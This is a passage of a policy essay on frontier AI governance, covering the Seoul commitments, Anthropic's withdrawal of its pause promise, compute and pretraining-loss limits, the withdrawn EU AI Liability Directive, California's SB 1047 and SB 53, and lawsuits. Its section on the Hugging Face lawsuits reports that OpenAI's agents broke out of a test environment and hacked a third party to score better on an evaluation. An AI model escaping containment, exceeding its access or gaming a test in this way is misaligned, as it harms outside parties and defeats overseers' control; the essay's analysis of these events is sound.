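Under paragraph II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, though the text does not specify who makes that judgment. Companies are expected to take "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They do not need those governments' consent, so a company that heard its government's objection and kept its threshold would still have complied.

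Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their own models and should consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate". Paragraph IV also leaves the judgement to the companies, which undertake to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The next sentence contains the strongest promise in any of these codes, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", but it applies only "in the extreme", when no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

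Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Its new model does well on written biology tests, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice in a real laboratory. The company can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, or that it has but filters on its answers bring the risk back down. It can also decide that it set the threshold badly and change it. It has to stop only if it can reach none of these conclusions.

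The commitments allow for the redrawing. Under their preamble, companies may change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as the science evolves, provided they explain the changes publicly. This includes the promise to halt, which is in paragraph IV. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

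The Seoul commitments still go further than the White House or G7 codes. They cover development as well as release, they require thresholds that someone could check, and critics can hold a company to its published framework. Several well-known supporters also saw them as a beginning. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks, but said in the same UK government release that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

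There is stronger evidence that industry shaped this text than that it shaped the 2023 codes, because companies had written the template before governments adopted it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, described the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices such as OpenAI's own framework. However, governments also wanted signatures from rival companies in several countries. As with the White House commitments, a requirement for outside approval would have needed every signatory's consent, and it is hard to imagine a body that Meta, Zhipu.ai and G42 would all have accepted.

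### The thresholds that governments were going to set

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. If they had done so, governments, not companies, would have chosen the thresholds, though companies would still have run the tests and judged the results.

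The next summit would have been a natural place to agree on shared thresholds. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the programme to include AI in the public interest, jobs, energy use and investment. The closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI set no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that the subject was now AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi took people, planet and progress as its themes, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven working areas. The voluntary commitments companies made there were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

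Shared thresholds therefore pass Polsby's test, since named governments openly undertook to develop them but did not deliver them at later summits. Companies had reason to welcome this, but governments also had their own motives. France had just announced €109 billion of AI investment, and a host trying to attract data centres has little interest in using its summit to discuss when to stop training models.

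Outside the summits, the demand for a halt grew. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree. It has gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter. Signing a web page takes little effort, so the number is weak evidence of public opinion, but it does show that the option did not disappear for lack of supporters. In September 2026 members of Congress proposed a law to ban superintelligence, and by then leading developers had again begun to discuss slowing down.

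### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic, which had made the promise first, withdrew it on 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit. It had already weakened the promise by then. Williams and Freund trace the escape clause through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, so a pause by Anthropic now depended on what its rivals did. Many readers still took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

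Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress. Third, one company acting alone probably could not meet the requirements for later models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

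Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that a halt to the company's training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards but moves protection against theft by states to the recommendations. It also adds a list of nonbinding public safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. Outsiders review these reports only in certain circumstances, and as of February none of the models required outside review.

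Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also dismayed at first, but came to a more favourable view. They preferred an open withdrawal to the two ways of keeping the promise. Pausing would, by Anthropic's own reasoning, have handed the lead to less careful developers. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a motive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would copy the withdrawal but not the reports.

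I find no clause in the Seoul text that would have prevented this.

The preamble lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic gave a long explanation. Its main reason for withdrawing was its competitors' progress. Firmer wording might have made the withdrawal more embarrassing, but only a rule that also bound those competitors could have slowed them.

### How compute became a reason to report

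In the 2023 open letter, compute was something developers might have to limit, but by the end of that year lawmakers were using it to decide which companies had to file reports.

President Biden's executive order required developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report how they secured it and how it did in red-team tests. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to demand this information. It did not limit the size of training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

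The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Developers have the same basic duties whether they trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations or 10^27, and the Act doesn't ban either model because of its size.

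Officials who are unsure where to set a compute threshold have a good reason, unrelated to lobbying, to make it a trigger for extra duties rather than a limit. Compute is a crude guide to danger, so any threshold will catch some harmless models. A trigger would only create some paperwork for the companies that make them, while a limit would ban useful products. But a trigger also does little about a model that really is dangerous, unless the duties include getting approval from someone outside the company who can refuse it.

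#### A limit with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed binding limits on AI training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal but monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

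An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a developer might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations and about 500 years to reach 10^26. A developer who wanted to break the limit in secret would therefore need far more chips than the agreement lets anyone keep unregistered. The limit is also severe, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times as much.

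Any such scheme can be tested against data on how Anthropic's models had improved, which the company released in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. A limit at 10^26, the figure in Biden's order, would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

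A limit at 10^24 operations would probably still have stopped these models, since a model would have to use less than a hundredth of 10^26 to stay under it. But the margin shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^24 in a little over four years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would happen in two years. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their agreement would allow lower limits later and ban research that makes training more efficient. That would close the gap in principle but make the treaty much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to count chips and also look for training methods that may exist only in a few people's heads.

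Users of the forum LessWrong argued over the consequences within hours. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest might have used more compute, and that what matters is how much the dangerous abilities need. The published evidence seems to support another commenter's more modest conclusion that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

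Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that regulators lower their compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This counts against the idea that companies always ask for weaker rules. However, the proposal concerns which developers should have duties, and would not cap anyone's training.

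### The case against stopping, and the replies

Companies' most common objection to a pause is competition. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and Anthropic adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research while less careful developers took the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Some people who feared AI also doubted that companies should pause alone. Mati, in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, thought a unilateral pause by a few laboratories in 2023 would probably have done harm, but wanted humanity to become better at pausing together.

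This argument is good against the Seoul design but poor against the 2023 letter, which called for everyone to stop and for governments to act if they did not. Williams and Freund use it against Anthropic, arguing that if the problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for binding rules. Opponents of pauses answer that rivalry between states is also a collective action problem, and no government has the authority to make both the United States and China stop.

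The two countries would therefore have to check on each other, and doubters think they could not. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes verification easier, but smaller and more efficient training runs make it harder. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure based on pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute limit, this measure would reflect better training methods. That matters because Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

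But companies can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's data, as Radar Digital summarises them, three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because the later stages of training had improved. Kaplan feared that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more of that later training, which carries its own safety risks. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so scores infinitely badly at predicting ordinary text. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick. The three researchers still favoured the limit, if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because they thought people could improve an imperfect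 standard once it existed.

Algorithmic progress raises another worry, known in the field as overhang. Suppose a limit holds for two years while researchers keep finding better methods that nobody may use at full scale. When the limit ends, or one company breaks it, developers apply two years of discoveries at once and progress jumps. Thieves could also take the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues accept these points but argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. To reduce the jump, governments could lift the limit gradually or restrict the research as well.

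Finally, a pause delays whatever good the next models would do. The investor Marc Andreessen made this objection in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. The objection is fairly easy to answer for a six-month pause, because people would keep the models they had, and the Future of Life Institute imagined a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed them and adapted. It is harder to answer for a halt that lasts decades, because people who are ill today would die waiting for treatments that better models might have found. Whether a long halt is worth that loss depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. The objection is therefore much stronger against the 2025 statement, which has no end date, than against the 2023 letter.

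## Liability: the withdrawn EU directive and two California bills

Liability, unlike a licence or a pause, lets a company choose its precautions. How much it spends on them depends on how much it expects to pay if something goes wrong.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on another month of testing, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a company that expects to pay for all the harm will do it. But if most victims cannot prove their case and the company expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, the testing saves it just $5 million, and it has no financial reason to test. A company worth only $2 billion would also skip the testing, because it can lose at most $2 billion in an accident, so the testing saves it only $10 million.

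Negligence is harder to prove for AI than for most products. The victim has to show that the company was careless, that the carelessness caused the accident, and that the accident caused the injury. Carelessness means falling short of reasonable care, and nobody has settled what reasonable care is for a frontier model. A court may look at what other developers do, so a code based on the companies' own practices could become the standard they are judged by.

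Causation is even harder to prove. A model computes its answers from billions of numbers, and even its developer usually can't say which part of the training produced a given answer. One company may have trained the model, another adjusted it and a third deployed it, and each can blame the others. The companies also hold nearly all the evidence.

None of the codes of 2023 and 2024 includes a promise to compensate victims. Companies could have made one without a new law, for example by agreeing to carry insurance. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to pay copyright judgments against business customers who used its AI assistants as intended, so voluntary promises to pay were a familiar idea.

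### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was meant to make these claims easier to prove. According to *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), it aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. Claimants would still have had to show fault under national law, but the directive would have given them two new legal tools.

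The first was court-ordered disclosure of evidence. The AI Act would make companies keep records on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical triage, but would give victims no right to see them, as EU Law Analysis (2023) pointed out. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case could ask the company for the evidence and, if it refused, go to court. According to the European Parliament's summary, the court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume it had breached its duty of care.

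The second device was a rebuttable presumption of causation, meaning that the court would assume a causal link unless the company disproved it. The claimant first had to establish three things:

- The company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did.
- What the system did had caused the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, which an outsider can hardly ever prove. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court thought that link excessively difficult to prove.

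On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called this a surprise and counted 37 withdrawn proposals in all. In March an official told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would make a final decision by August, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). The Commission withdrew the proposal later that year.

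The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed the directive and welcomed its withdrawal. IAPP noted that the decision came as the technology industry was pushing for simpler rules. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted a stronger directive, because consumers would still have had to prove fault under the proposal. Axel Voss, the centre-right German who led the Parliament's work on the directive, worried in July 2024 that it would overlap with the new product liability rules. But according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he saw enough loopholes in those rules to go ahead with the directive. After the withdrawal, he accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit only the big technology companies.

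JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit on the day the Commission adopted its work programme. Some observers suspected American pressure behind the withdrawal, though a speech given that day is very unlikely to have changed the programme's text. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. After more than two years, neither the Parliament nor the member states had adopted a position on it. Industry got what it wanted, but disagreement among governments would probably have ended the proposal anyway, though more slowly.

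#### The product law that remained

The EU may also have had less need for the withdrawn directive after October 2024, when it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The law firm Reed Smith thought the revised directive and ordinary civil law should be enough. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so models already on sale remain under the older law unless their developers substantially modify them.

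The revised directive imposes strict liability, so the victim does not have to show that the company was careless. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

For example, suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients. It ranks a woman with chest pains as non-urgent, she waits four hours, and a heart attack permanently damages her heart. A cardiologist is willing to testify that prompt treatment would have prevented most of the damage. The patient suspects that the developer trained the system mainly on the records of men, whose symptoms often differ from women's.

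The cardiologist's evidence connects the low ranking to the patient's injury, but under ordinary fault law the patient must also show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the ranking. The developer has the training records, and in many European countries she has little power to get them. Even if she gets them, the developer can argue that the system might have ranked her low regardless of its training data.

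Under the withdrawn directive, she could have asked a court for the records. If they showed that the developer had broken the AI Act's rules on training data, and the court found it reasonably likely that the breach had affected her ranking, the court would have presumed that it had. The developer could have rebutted that presumption by retraining the system on balanced data and showing that it still ranked her low.

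Under the revised product law, she does not need to prove that the developer was careless. Here too, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She is better off than she would be under the withdrawn directive alone.

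If the system had instead ranked loan applicants and wrongly turned her down, the revised law would not help her, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company hacked by somebody's AI agent cannot use it. The withdrawn directive would have helped in all these cases, as long as national law allowed a claim.

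Unless a country opts out, the revised law also exempts developers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception could matter a great deal for frontier models, because their developers often say they cannot predict what the models will be able to do.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

California came much closer to adopting AI liability rules. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins that August, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53.

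| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and of some adapted versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Standard for release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | None, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks |
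| Harm-based enforcement | The attorney general can seek damages, and can seek the largest penalties if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | None; fines are for breaking the law's own duties, whether or not anyone suffers harm |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training begins | None |
| Audits | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | None; large developers describe any use of outside evaluators |
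| Disclosure | A safety plan and audit reports, with redactions | A safety framework and a report with each new frontier model; summaries of risks from internal use go to the state |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

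If a model's training compute cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the attorney general would need to prove 50 separate violations to reach $50 million. Both bills protected whistleblowers, but neither gave injured people a new right to sue. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care might still have influenced private lawsuits.

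#### The objections to SB 1047

OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, because the technology posed risks to national security and a patchwork of state laws would be confusing. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Congress had passed no such rules, which weakens the case for leaving them to the federal government.

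Meta and others who publish model weights objected that the bill held developers responsible for what strangers did with their models. It also required developers to be able to shut their models down, which they could not do for downloaded copies. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the developer still had to take reasonable care against misuse, including by people who had adapted the model. Opponents thought this would lead careful lawyers to advise against publishing weights at all. That would hurt university researchers and small companies, which depend on open models, but a dangerous model is also more likely to be misused if anyone can remove its safeguards.

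Critics also said that terms like "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" were too vague without accepted testing standards. They thought the bill relied on speculative dangers and, much as IBM had in 2023, preferred regulating harmful uses to regulating the technology. Supporters replied that courts regularly apply "reasonable care" to new products. The vagueness also lets liability work without a list of tests, but a company may learn what the law required only after an accident.

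In his veto message, Newsom conceded that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, with room to adapt as the systems changed.

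Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047 was a good one, as Kaplan's figures on the training of Claude later showed. But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so its reporting requirement for new models may leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. SB 53 also has no test based on how people use a system. Newsom's two most specific objections to SB 1047 therefore also apply to the bill he signed, which suggests that the strength of SB 1047's duties mattered more to his veto than he admitted.

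Industry has not always tried to keep liability off the agenda. Anthropic, a leading developer, argued for it, though as an alternative to supervision. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to drop most enforcement before harm occurred, and instead to hold a company responsible if a catastrophe happened and its safety plan had been inadequate. Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, and the company then concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

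#### Was SB 53 a gain?

SB 53 was a clear gain over the law in force in September 2025, though it looks like a defeat for supporters of liability when compared with SB 1047. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 made this a legal duty. It also prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks or making materially false claims about catastrophic risk. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

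SB 53 may also help people who sue, because it leaves existing liability law in place and lets them compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU code of practice, which would have let them sign a voluntary code instead of obeying a state law.

Newsom had the most visible role in narrowing the options between the first bill and the second. After vetoing SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill and was running an AI start-up. The group's report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, and Wiener built SB 53 on it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits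 from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Companies had lobbied openly for a veto, and Newsom's reasons overlapped with theirs, so their influence is more plausible here than in the White House commitments. But the episode doesn't fit Bachrach and Baratz's idea of an issue kept out of politics, because the legislature debated liability, amended the bill and passed it before Newsom publicly vetoed it. In the setter model's terms, Newsom could veto a bill and the default was no state law on frontier safety, so Wiener had to offer something Newsom would sign.

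### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability without the safety filters it uses in its products. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part to get data that would help them score better on the test. The harm therefore came from a developer-run evaluation, the tool the codes rely on most.

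Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The suit relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The state's hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission, so LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the Hugging Face break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

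Another difficulty for LASST is that the agents hacked someone else. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show an injury of its own, and it claims that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. It seeks a court order but no damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons". Liability deters a company only if someone with a good claim is willing to sue, and firms in the same industry may prefer to stay on good terms.

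On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September and, the complaint alleges, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If a state attorney general has trouble getting evidence, a private victim will probably have more, which is the problem the EU's disclosure provision was meant to solve.

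OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI can reasonably complain that it is unfair to be singled out for a problem other companies share, but this does not show that it took enough care.

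Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the fines would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled users, they would total $2.5 billion.

Lawsuits can also bring back options that codes and legislatures have left out. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If the judge granted this, OpenAI would face something like independent approval, which no code contains and no American legislature has enacted. Courts are poorly suited to designing such a system, because a judge hears only the parties to one case and can bind only the company being sued.

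In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework (Reuters, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). It also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

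Anthropic's prospectus warnings show that possible liability can make a company tell investors about dangers even when no AI law requires it. Anthropic may not expect to lose such cases, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over one that they left out.

### Protection in return for a published plan

Some legislators have proposed giving companies more certainty by limiting what victims can claim. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties. PPC Land reports that the protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports.

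OpenAI supported this approach, saying it reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strong liability for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that publication was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection from liability". He thought the law should increase developers' liability instead.

Limiting liability can be reasonable when a technology is useful and the worst accident would bankrupt any company. The United States has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, but operators of large reactors must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, so there is money to compensate victims. A company can publish a safety plan without setting aside any money for victims. Under SB 3444, the developer deciding whether to spend $20 million on testing would not reduce the damages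 it might owe by running the tests, as long as it had published its reports and skipping the tests was careless rather than reckless.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a different frontier safety bill, SB 315, in July 2026. According to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026), it requires frontier developers to publish frameworks explaining how they comply with industry safety standards. SB 53 and SB 3444 both rely on published plans, but a claimant in California can use the plan as evidence against the company, while SB 3444 would let the company use having published the plan as a defence.

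## The EU code of practice: a fight over clauses within a fixed menu

Unlike the White House, G7 and Seoul texts, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is based on a statute, the AI Act. Its lobbying history is unusually well documented because campaigners saw some of the companies' private papers and compared them with successive drafts. Companies fought hard over the wording and won several changes, but the AI Act had settled most of the code's contents before drafting began in September 2024.

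### What the Act settled in advance

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the providers' main duties, which are to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", ranging from evaluating the models to protecting them against theft.

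These duties require developers to run their own evaluations, disclose information and maintain security. Neither article requires a licence or outside approval, limits compute, or provides for a pause. The Commission had left compensation for victims to a separate directive, which it later withdrew.

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the code should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which makes them a minimum. In practice the drafters had little reason to go much further. A company signs the code to show that it complies with those two articles, so it would gain nothing by accepting a duty that they do not contain. A committee of experts also cannot create a licensing authority, which requires legislation. Google, Microsoft and Meta complained in 2025 that the drafts went beyond the scope of the Act, but they were objecting to fairly modest clauses and would have had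 a much stronger case against a clause on outside approval.

Article 56 also set the default by letting the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Under the setter model, companies should therefore have had less bargaining power than they had at Seoul, where refusing to sign brought no new duties.

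### Who wanted what in 2023

Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiated the Act behind closed doors in the second half of 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, used freedom of information requests to get lobbying papers from the Swedish government for *Byte by byte* (2023). In these papers, Microsoft asked to remove "references to independent experts" from the duties on developers and to exempt models that were not on the market. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

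In October the negotiators considered a top tier of "very capable foundation models", which independent auditors would check regularly. The tier would have covered about ten companies. Google urged them to reject it, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. The comparison does not help Google much, since a carmaker needs official approval, including crash tests, before it can sell a new type of car in the EU.

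Microsoft's position in Brussels is hard to reconcile with what it said in Washington. In March 2023 it told the Commission to regulate the risks of applications, not the technology. In May it proposed that the United States license highly capable models, possibly on condition that outside experts test them. By September it wanted independent experts removed from the European text. The contrast fits the suspicion that companies find it easier to support strict rules where no law is close to passing, though the two legal systems differ and a company may object to one draft and not to another.

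Corporate Europe Observatory also found that industry and trade associations had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, and 185 of the 277 that members of the European Parliament registered. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles, in the format the negotiators were using. The meeting counts are evidence of access but not of persuasion, and the companies in those meetings did not all want the same things.

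In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy made the most radical proposal, a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of statutory rules for foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments wanted no sanctions at first, and that one parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war". France and Germany had their own reasons to want what American companies wanted. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up then a few months old, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, campaigned against the rules in public.

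The three governments lost on the main point, because the final Act has binding duties and fines. Before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded that lobbying had "largely succeeded" in keeping out requirements for foundation models, but the result was stricter than it expected. The Act did drop the independent auditors, however. Article 55 makes the provider responsible for evaluation, and a recital (an explanatory passage that creates no duties) mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice open. Microsoft had asked for this change, but so many others were pushing in the same direction that nobody can say whose pressure mattered most.

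### Four disputes over the text

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation at Seoul and is unlikely to side with the companies. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

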